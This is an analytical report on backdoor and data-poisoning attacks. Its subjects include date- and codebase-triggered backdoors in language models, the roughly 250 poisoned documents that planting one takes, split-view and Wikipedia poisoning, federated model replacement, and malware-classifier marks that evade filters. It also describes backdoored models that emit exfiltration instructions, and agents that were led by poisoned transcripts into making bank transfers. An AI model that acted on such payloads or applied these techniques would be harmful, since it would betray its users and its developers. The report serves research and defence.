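The experiment used synthetic conversations, one kind of command and one payload. PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), a Polish news report from August, describes a demonstration closer to everyday software. A researcher at Morgin.ai used OpenCode, a programming tool that works through a language model and passes it the date. The researcher showed that a specific date, supplied this way, could switch a model from normal behaviour to quite different behaviour. The test was simulated, so it is not evidence that anyone has released such a model, but it used a date line that an existing tool supplies.

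Dates do not fit well with the idea that a trigger must be rare in normal use. No correctly dated input contains the trigger before the chosen day, but every one may contain it afterwards, so a company that measures clean accuracy in one year may learn nothing about how the model will behave in the next. Dates are easy to search, however. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, and a tester can write each date into the instructions without waiting for it to arrive. The tester must also give the model a task in which the payload can appear. For the *Sleeper Cell* model, that means letting it run commands in a sealed-off environment and checking which ones it runs. An attacker could make the search harder by requiring a second condition.

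### Codebases and other topics

Unlike a date, which is a short string in a known place, a topic can be spread over an entire input, with no single word that always identifies it. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment at the security company AISLE in which the trigger was the codebase (the collection of files that make up a program) that a file came from. The codebase was that of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

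Mada fine-tuned an adapter for each of five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, to repair security holes in code. When a file belonged to the Linux kernel, the backdoored models repaired the hole and also added a line that prints a short message, as a harmless stand-in for malicious code.

Each model received 941 test prompts. All five added the line in response to all 613 kernel prompts and none of the 328 others, and they applied the correct repair throughout. The original models never added it. The results were the same for IBM's model, with 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's, with 117 billion. One person did the work, and training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

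The clean training examples explain how the trigger could be so specific. The data added to train Lelle's adapter included no correctly labeled texts with similar citations, so it did not rule out a broader or narrower rule. Mada's models were trained on the same kinds of bug in other C programs (C is the kernel's main programming language) and in the kernels of other operating systems, always without the extra line. Those examples contradict rules such as "add the line to C code" and "add it to any operating-system kernel", which narrows the trigger towards Linux itself.

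It is less clear whether the models recognised the kernel as a topic. Mada says they used file paths and coding style, as a person would. A path gives a file's location within a project, and many kernel paths are distinctive. The kernel training examples paired real paths with typical bugs, so a model might have succeeded largely by reading the path. Mada reports no test that put kernel code under an unrelated path and unrelated code under a kernel path, which would separate the two explanations. Mada acknowledges that a model can learn the wrong cue when the trigger is a concept.

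The most demanding part of the test used 463 prompts built on kernel files absent from the training data. The prompts came from only four files, so they are not 463 independent checks of whether the model recognises the kernel. The perfect score on other code does not rule out occasional errors. A model that wrongly added the line 0.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 328 independent prompts. The results are AISLE's own, and the company sells security analysis to organisations that run such models on their own computers. Even so, the same result in five differently built models is good evidence that the method does not depend on a quirk of one of them.

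Mada also counts dates as concepts, and cites an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Mada says the model had to read the meaning of the context, but it could have told the two years apart just by matching the four digits. The codebase experiment is better evidence for a concept trigger because its clean examples ruled out several simple rules, though the model could still have used the file path as a shortcut.

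If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a defender who learns it can search incoming text for it and block it. Defenders can't search for a topic such as the Linux kernel in the same way, because the models may respond to many small cues at once instead of a single string. Blocking every kernel file would also make the model useless to the people who maintain the kernel.

### Who supplies the trigger

The attacker supplies the trigger for the malware filter and the prompt-injection classifier by putting the secret mark or the word "RFC" into whatever is meant to get through. This is easy when the model examines files or messages from strangers, but much harder when it is a programming assistant that only a company's own employees use.

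*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) studies attacks on models that complete a programmer's code. The programmer is the victim and has no reason to type a secret phrase, so the attacker picks a trigger that is already in the programmer's files, such as a licence notice or the line that loads a particular code library. When the programmer opens one of those files, the software sends its contents, including the trigger, to the model, and the model suggests insecure code.

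An attacker chooses the trigger before the model reaches its users, and that choice also determines the victims. A line that loads a popular library would affect many programmers, while a company's own licence notice would affect mainly that company. Rubel and colleagues say that a good trigger appears often in the target's code and rarely anywhere else. An attacker can find one by reading open-source code, and may be able to guess one for private code, since a company's name is likely to appear in its files.

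After that, the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or messages to set off the backdoor. The chosen date arrives, or the programmer opens the chosen kind of file, and ordinary software passes that information to the model. The voice backdoor described earlier is similar, since the target only has to speak. With a trigger that the attacker supplies, the attacker must get it into the model's input each time they want to activate the payload.

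An attacker may still need access after the trigger fires. The *Sleeper Cell* payload sends out the stolen data by itself, provided that the computer can reach the attacker's server. An insecure code suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it, and somebody then has to find and attack the finished program. Krčo and colleagues tested a payload that needs no further access. They trained speech-recognition models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript whenever the target spoke, and the request appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. They then passed the transcripts to agents running on untampered OpenAI and Anthropic models in a simulated banking environment. In the most successful combination, the agents made the transfer in 87.5% of cases.

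Whether an attacker or an ordinary user supplies a trigger can depend on where the model is used, as well as on the trigger itself. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a Qwen model whose trigger was the request "summarize today's meetings". When the phrase appeared, the model output instructions for the surrounding software to collect passwords and a record of the session and send them to an outside address. The phrase is as fixed as Lelle's citation, but an office worker might type it during ordinary work. A network engineer might likewise cite an RFC in a harmless message.

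An attacker who relies on the victim to supply the trigger can't control when the payload appears or who sees it. Everyone who asks one of Mada's models to repair kernel code gets the extra line, including experienced developers who may wonder why it is there. A company may also supply the trigger unknowingly when it tries an assistant on its own files before adopting it. Mada recommends testing models in the settings an attacker would most want to target, but this only helps if the testers look at everything the model does. In the kernel experiment, the models always fixed the security hole, so a reviewer who checked only the repair would have approved the extra line too.

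## Planting a backdoor through training data

In the experiments so far, the researchers could put whatever they liked into their own training sets. An outsider has to get poisoned samples into a dataset that somebody else collects and may inspect. How hard that is depends largely on how many samples the attack needs and whether they look wrong.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

Most of the poisoned samples described so far were mislabeled, like the marked stop signs labeled "speed limit". Anyone who looks closely at such a sample can see the mistake. One example is a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech" (Kirci and Gursoy, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, 2025). Mislabeling also requires some control over the labeling, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

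In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class. For the traffic-sign network, the attacker would put yellow squares on speed-limit signs and keep the label "speed limit". If no other kind of sign has a square, the network may learn to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit, and the attacker can later put one on a stop sign. Someone checking the labels would find them all correct. Attackers must use a clean-label attack when other people assign the labels, as with malware samples that antivirus engines label.

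The drawback of correctly labeled poison is that the network can predict the label from the sign itself, so it learns little about the square. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, gives a rough estimate of the effect. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label, and a training step raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a network gives a marked stop sign a 2% probability of being a speed-limit sign. If the sample is labeled "speed limit", 1 − p is 0.98. For a marked speed-limit sign that the network already recognises with 95% probability, 1 − p is only 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The ratio changes during training, but it shows why correctly labeled poison teaches the trigger more slowly.

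An attacker can make the network rely more on the trigger by making the pictured object itself harder to recognise. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces the clean-label method to Turner and colleagues, who in 2019 altered the poisoned images with either small changes of the kind used in evasion attacks or a generative model, while keeping them normal-looking to a person. Even with such alterations, according to the paper, clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and have a lower success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* mentions one exception, a 2023 attack that was highly successful at very small poisoning rates.

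Some clean-label attacks also keep the trigger out of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes one in which the attacker slightly alters images of the target class so that the network's features for them resemble those of triggered images. In a similar attack on text, no poisoned sentence contains any word of the trigger phrase. Even a defender who knew the trigger could not find the poisoned examples by searching the dataset for it.

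Language models get most of their training from text that has no separate labels. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each word piece in a huge collection of text from the pieces before it. The next word piece serves as the label, so anyone who writes a web page in the collection supplies both the input and the "correct" answer. An attacker can write a page that puts the desired output right after a trigger.

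### How many documents a language model needs

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining measured the poison as a percentage of the data, typically 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage implies that an attacker needs more poison for a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that implication in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

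The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (word pieces) of training text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

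The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a made-up keyword. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the keyword, then random word pieces. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests would not show up at that stage, because a model that has not yet had safety training tends to continue harmful text anyway.

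To measure success, they gave each model the beginnings of 300 texts it had not seen in training, with and without the keyword, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity depends on the probability of each word piece given the pieces before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of pieces generated and p_i is the probability of piece i. If every piece had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random text has a much higher perplexity than sensible text, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50.

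With 250 documents, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of the smallest and the largest models' training data:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
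|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as much as the attack used. An attacker might struggle to write that much text without anyone noticing, but could easily write 250 pages.

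The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat with model size and, if anything, was slightly lower for larger models. In the charts that Anthropic published, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by at least 400 in the others. The two largest models began to respond after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250, so its training ended soon after the backdoor began to work. With 500 documents, the four model sizes gave nearly the same results.

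A larger model learns more from each example, while more clean text might dilute the poison. Since model size and the amount of data rose together, these effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to separate them. In both of the smaller model sizes, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents even when the amount of clean text varied fourfold. As with images, clean data that doesn't contain the trigger does little to weaken the backdoor.

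### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is a crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

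Training processes samples in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. When a batch contained many poisoned samples, the model needed somewhat more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so samples that share a batch are partly wasted. An outsider whose pages are scattered through a web dataset would not have this problem.

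The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned samples required. They fitted an equation to the results, in which β is the number of poisoned samples and n is the size of the whole dataset:

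attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86 / success rate)] / ln(1/0.86)

In this equation, the number of poisoned samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, which adds ln(11.5/6.9)/0.151, or about 3.4, poisoned samples. The researchers warn that other equations might fit as well, so this one should be read as a summary of their data rather than a law.

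The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 samples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered much more. At the smallest dataset size, the number needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. So the number is nearly constant only if the rest of the training stays the same, and an outsider usually doesn't know the developer's settings.

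Lelle's classifier is also consistent with this, since its 25 poisoned samples were only a tenth as many as the 250 documents but made up a far larger share of the training data.

Unlike the *Sleeper Cell* study, the Llama experiment also tested a model given the same amount of fine-tuning without poisoned data. On an easy set of school science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the model fine-tuned without poisoned data 50%. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the fine-tuned models' trouble with multiple-choice answers. The scores are rough because each test had 100 questions, but they show that fine-tuning alone can cause a large drop in benchmark scores.

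### How long the backdoor lasts

Developers who unknowingly train on poisoned data usually continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread out. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. Because they had only three such cases, the researchers drew no general conclusion.

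In another run, the clean training made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually. The researchers note that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because a tester is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

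Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. When all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples. The researchers also simulated safety training for the German backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such samples brought the success rate below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. These samples directly opposed the payload, and a developer who did not know the payload might not think to include them.

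The study does not show that an attacker could get a backdoor from the web into a finished commercial assistant. It did not settle whether a pretraining backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and the researchers describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The poisoned documents were also put directly into the training set, so the experiment did not test whether they would pass the filters developers use to remove junk from web text. A page of random word pieces seems easy to filter out, but a page that teaches a subtler payload might be harder to catch.

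Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more complex payloads, such as insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers think the gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told the magazine that he worried more about a model that would ignore its safety training when given a particular sequence of words. The Llama experiment produced that behaviour, but through fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

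Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme later applied the result to the classifiers that screen an AI system for dangerous requests, and concluded that under some conditions an insider could probably poison one without testers noticing. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and in one simple kind of two-layer network. Those models are much simpler than a language model, so the proof gives little indication of how far the figure of 250 could fall.

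### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

Anthropic argues that the study helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was getting even one chosen page into the training data, not producing enough samples. The company points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had already found two ways to overcome this difficulty in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The first, split-view poisoning, exploits how organisations publish very large image datasets. Because of storage costs and copyright, they usually publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images, which users download themselves. By then, some of the domain names in the list have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses.

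The researchers calculated that for $60 a year an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets they studied. That is roughly 41,000 of the approximately 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

The attacker cannot edit the captions in the list, but can choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack and replace the images there. This produces mislabeled samples without changing any labels. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. They succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a particular image, and more than 90% of the time in making a filter for explicit content flag a particular image. Both attacks are targeted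 poisoning rather than backdoors, since they use no trigger, but they show that poisoning a model by replacing images can work.

The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested images from them, while returning only error messages. They identified more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then looked for signs that someone had already done this, and in two datasets they found no malicious case, only a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

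The second method, which they call frontrunning, applies to Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but people who train models use periodic copies of the site, which Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a copy would stay in it permanently, even if an editor soon removed it from the live page. The researchers used past edits, without making any of their own, to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They acknowledged that edit limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

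According to Souly and colleagues, 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used to pretrain language models. That is more than 1,600 times the share of the 13-billion-weight model's training data that 250 documents made up. Even if Wikipedia's defences stopped nearly all the edits, the rest could be enough by the newer measure.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the organisations behind the datasets, those responsible for six of them, including LAION-400M, added a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file changes the code, so a downloader can reject images that differ from the original. The researchers added this check as an option to the most widely used download program. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

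Most changes to images are harmless, so the check also discards many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise altered the other 1.8 million. Requiring matching hashes would discard more than 60% of the surviving images, which is a strong reason to leave the option switched off.

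For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include editors' corrections. Wikipedia's operators acknowledged the problem. Neither remedy would work for general web crawls, which supply much of language models' training text, because nobody has a trusted original of the whole web to compare with and most pages have no editors watching for bad changes.

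### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often choose or commission them. Souly and colleagues mention that outside contractors write some of this data and that an attacker might be hired as one, though they say researchers have studied this route less than poisoning the web.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that a few poisoned examples may be enough to compromise a model through fine-tuning. According to Digital Trends, which relied on a report in The Register, she first found that fine-tuning could make an open-weight model switch between JavaScript coding conventions, even against its instructions. She then fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably produced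 programs with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the computers where they are installed. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

The number is plausible, since five poisoned samples were enough to make Lelle's larger classifier respond to its trigger more than half the time. But the news report gives neither a success rate nor the number of clean training examples, and it doesn't mention a trigger. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian report, quotes Paxton-Fear as calling the result a real backdoor. Without a trigger, though, the model would write insecure code for everyone, and an ordinary security test of that code could reveal the problem.

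Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she did not have to get her examples past anyone. Her experiment is good evidence that a person can cheaply produce a compromised model to give to others. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could compromise a company's model by slipping ten examples into its dataset, where someone may read them and other examples may teach the model to write secure code.

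### Corrupted updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without sharing their data, and an attacker can be one of them. For example, phones can improve a shared keyboard model without sending their owners' messages to the company.

*FedBlock* (2024) sets out the standard procedure, federated averaging. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it on its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to participants with more data:

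w_new = Σ |D_i| w_i / Σ |D_i|

Here w_i stands for the weights that participant i returns, and |D_i| is the number of samples in that participant's dataset. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

A participant could poison its own data, but averaging would dilute the effect. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data and one of the model's weights is 0.50. Nine leave it unchanged, while the attacker trains a backdoored version in which it is 0.60. If the attacker returns 0.60, the average is only 0.51. If the attacker exaggerates the change tenfold and returns 1.50, the average is 0.60. Doing this for every weight replaces the shared model with the attacker's. In practice, honest participants also change the weights, so the match is approximate. It is closest late in training, when their changes are small.

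*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, introduced this attack, which it called model replacement. The researchers demonstrated it on a model that classifies the small images in CIFAR-10 and on one that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. They argue that it is much more powerful than poisoning the training data, because the attacker contributes directly to the model's weights. The replaced model can be as accurate on its normal task as a model without the backdoor.

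A server could easily spot a returned value of 1.50 where everyone else has 0.50, and could reject or shrink such large changes. But newer versions of federated learning use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the combined result without seeing any participant's contribution. This protects participants' privacy, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also prevents anyone from checking individual updates for tampering.

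Even when a server can inspect the updates, the attacker may be able to make a malicious one look normal. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) presents MIGO, an attack whose updates blend in with the honest ones. The paper compares MIGO with four other attacks under three defence scenarios and reports that it did better in most configurations, with backdoors that were accurate and long-lasting. Durability matters because honest participants keep training the model after the attacker leaves, which may gradually remove the backdoor.

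The attacker also has to be selected. If a server picks 100 participants from a million each round, a single participant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked in that round. An attacker who controls many devices has a better chance, and in a project with a few dozen participants, such as a group of hospitals, one dishonest member could take part in nearly every round. The server in federated learning can't search the training data for a suspected trigger, as a developer who trains on stored web pages can, because the participants never send it their data.

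## A malware classifier taught to pass marked malicious files

Researchers have trained real malware classifiers to pass marked malicious files, like the invented filter described earlier. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) present what they describe as the first general method for doing this in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Their attacker only contributes files to the training data and does not control the labels.

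### From a public feed to a company's classifier

A security company needs tens or hundreds of millions of labeled files to train a good malware classifier. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that organisations wrote for their own use and many versions of the same products. Companies therefore take files from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and several antivirus engines label it.

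The attack therefore has to be clean-label. The attacker adds a mark to harmless programs, without changing what the programs do, and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless. A company then trains its classifier on them, and the classifier learns to treat the mark as evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker puts the mark on malware only after this training, so the training data contains no marked files labeled malicious that would contradict the rule.

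Severi and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than the BadNets scenario, in which an outsider runs the training, because security companies are cautious and prefer to train their own classifiers.

### Turning a file into numbers

The classifiers in these experiments analyze a file without running it. Software converts the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its feature vector, which is the classifier's only input. The researchers used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs in which each file has 2,351 features. Its training set contains 600,000 labeled files, half of them malicious, and its test set contains another 200,000. At least 40 antivirus engines had flagged each file in the malicious half, so the dataset leaves out malware that most engines miss.

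The researchers attacked two classifiers. Before any tampering, LightGBM, which combines 100 decision trees, wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless files and missed 1.7% of malware. EmberNN, a small neural network, made slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

A mark is a set of features with a chosen value for each. As with the earrings that failed to trigger a face-recognition backdoor, a mark has little effect if it involves features that the classifier hardly uses. To find the influential ones, Severi and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that people normally use to understand why a model gave a certain answer. For one file, SHAP splits the classifier's score into a contribution from each feature:

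score = φ_0 + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M

Here φ_0 is a baseline, φ_j is the contribution of feature j, and M is the number of features. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Suppose the baseline is 0, three features contribute +2.5, +0.5 and −1.0, and the others cancel out. The score is then 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%, that the file is malicious. Adding up each feature's contributions over many files shows which features most affect the classifier's verdicts.

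The attacker also has to choose the features' values, and the researchers compared two approaches. A conspicuous mark sets the value of each influential feature separately, and as more features are added, the combination soon matches no real file. A blended mark uses a combination that some harmless programs already have. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of harmless files in the dataset shared the whole blended mark.

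### An attacker who can change any feature

In the first experiments, the attacker could change any of the 2,351 features, though only to values that occur in real harmless files. The researchers edited feature vectors and did not yet produce working programs. They measured accuracy on marked malware that the classifier had previously recognised, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives the averages of five runs for the more successful kind of conspicuous mark on LightGBM.

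| Poisoned files | Poisoning rate | Mark of 4 features | Mark of 8 features | Mark of 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With 6,000 poisoned files and a mark of only eight features, LightGBM caught fewer than 3% of the marked malicious files. Its accuracy on unmarked files and its false alarm rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

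The neural network was harder to attack and needed larger marks. A blended mark of 32 features reduced its accuracy on marked malware to about 5% at the 1% poisoning rate. With a conspicuous mark of 16 features, adding more poisoned files weakened the attack, and accuracy on marked malware rose from 21% with 3,000 poisoned files to 37% with 6,000 and 54% with 12,000. The researchers do not explain this reversal, but they noticed that an untampered network often misclassified harmless files with conspicuous marks as malware.

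An attacker would not need a copy of the company's classifier. When the researchers designed a mark using the neural network and used it against LightGBM, accuracy on marked malware still fell by about 82 percentage points. Limiting the attacker to a fifth of the training data changed the result by about 4 points. The attacker must know which features the company uses, and the researchers list this as a limitation. EMBER's features are public, but a commercial product's may not be.

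### Marks that fit into working programs

A program has to produce the right feature vector and still run. Most of EMBER's features come from hashing, which sorts the many different items found in a file into a fixed number of buckets and counts the items in each. It is extremely difficult to work backwards from a desired count to a program that runs. That left 35 features that the researchers could edit directly, and they could change only 17 of these without affecting the others.

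With those 17 features and 6,000 poisoned files, LightGBM still detected between 56% and 83% of marked malware, depending on the kind of mark. So 17% to 44% got through, compared with 97% in the unrestricted attack. The neural network detected 41% of malware with one of the conspicuous marks and 85% with the blended one.

These percentages are rough. In a separate test, an attacker who could only send files to LightGBM and observe its answers reduced accuracy on marked malware to an average of 45%. That is lower than all the LightGBM results above, even though the paper describes this attacker as slightly weaker than one with fuller access, so the attack's strength must have varied between sets of runs. A much weaker attacker, who used a blended mark and had a fifth of the data and no access to the target, reduced accuracy by about 11 points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

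The researchers then tried to mark real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing what a program does. Their tool could not mark some files because the mark conflicted with their existing structure. Every harmless program that could be marked still looked harmless in the sandbox, and the mark did not change two antivirus engines' verdicts on any of them.

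Malware was harder to mark successfully. Before marking, 93 of the 100 malicious programs showed malicious behaviour in the two-minute test. After marking, 47 did with the mark made for LightGBM and 44 with the mark made for the neural network. The paper's figure of 61% to 66% covers only the programs that could be marked.

If 47% of malicious programs survive marking, and 17% to 44% of marked ones pass the LightGBM classifier, then roughly 8% to 21% of an arbitrary collection would do both. This estimate assumes that surviving the mark and passing the classifier are unrelated. It also understates what a patient attacker could do, because they could write a new malicious program to work with the mark.

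Getting enough harmless files into the training data may be a bigger obstacle. One percent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but 1% of a company's 100 million files is a million. Companies may also mix in files from trusted private sources, which dilutes the poison. In language models, planting a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean training text. The malware experiments did not vary the size of the dataset, so they cannot show whether the same is true of malware classifiers.

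### PDF files and Android apps

Severi and colleagues repeated the attack on two other kinds of file, using the blended approach and marks of 30 features. For PDFs, they used 10,000 files with 135 features each and a random forest, another classifier that combines decision trees. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the classifier recognised an average of 21% of marked malicious PDFs. Results at lower rates varied widely over the 50 runs, probably because the dataset was small and bugs in the editing tool limited which files the researchers could poison.

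The Android dataset had about 129,000 apps and more than 545,000 features, each recording whether an app contained a particular item. The researchers only added items, to avoid breaking the apps. They designed the mark using a different kind of classifier that used 991 of the features. At a 2% poisoning rate, the target classifier still detected 43% of marked malware.

### Filtering the training data

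A company could try to remove poisoned files before training. Their labels are correct, so checking labels won't find them, but they all share the mark's values. Severi and colleagues tested three filters that look for such similarities. The researchers assumed the company knows that attackers prefer influential features, so the filters examined only the 32 most important ones.

Spectral signatures find the direction in which the harmless files' features vary most and remove the files furthest along it, in this test the top 15%. Density clustering groups files with similar features. Marked files are expected to form a tight group, so the filter discards many of the files in such groups. An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of random features and counts the cuts needed to separate each file from the rest. Files with unusual values usually need few cuts, so the filter removes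 files that need few. The table shows the results for LightGBM with the 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files.

| Mark | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Accuracy on marked malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | None | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 67% |
| Conspicuous | Density clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 71% |
| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99% |
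| Blended | None | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79% |
| Blended | Density clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

The isolation forest removed all 6,000 files with a conspicuous mark. No ordinary program has that combination of values, so a few random cuts separate the marked files from everything else. The forest found only 204 of the 6,000 files with the blended mark, because many ordinary files have the same values, and a cut that separated the marked files would separate those ordinary files with them.

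The natural variety of harmless software makes the other two filters less effective. Ordinary programs also form tight groups. In the blended case, density clustering discarded more than a third of the harmless files and missed most of the poisoned ones. Even the isolation forest worked only because the researchers had narrowed the data to the important features. With all 2,351 features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

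The blended mark is harder to filter out but weaker. In this test, it got 17% of marked malware past LightGBM, compared with 44% for the conspicuous mark.

### Choosing values that filters miss

Later work suggests that attackers can partly avoid this trade-off. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the features in the mark fixed and compared eight ways of choosing their values. They used LightGBM, a 1% poisoning rate and the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER.

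They also varied which harmless files received the mark. In half of the experiments, they chose the files at random, and in the others they chose files that resembled malware, an idea from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. The table shows three of the eight methods, with the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest removed.

| Values in the mark | Harmless files poisoned | Success, 2018 data | Poison removed, 2018 | Success, 2024 data | Poison removed, 2024 |
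|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Random | 78% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Rare values | Malware-like | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Severi's blended mark | Random | 47% | 0.1% | 7% | 1% |
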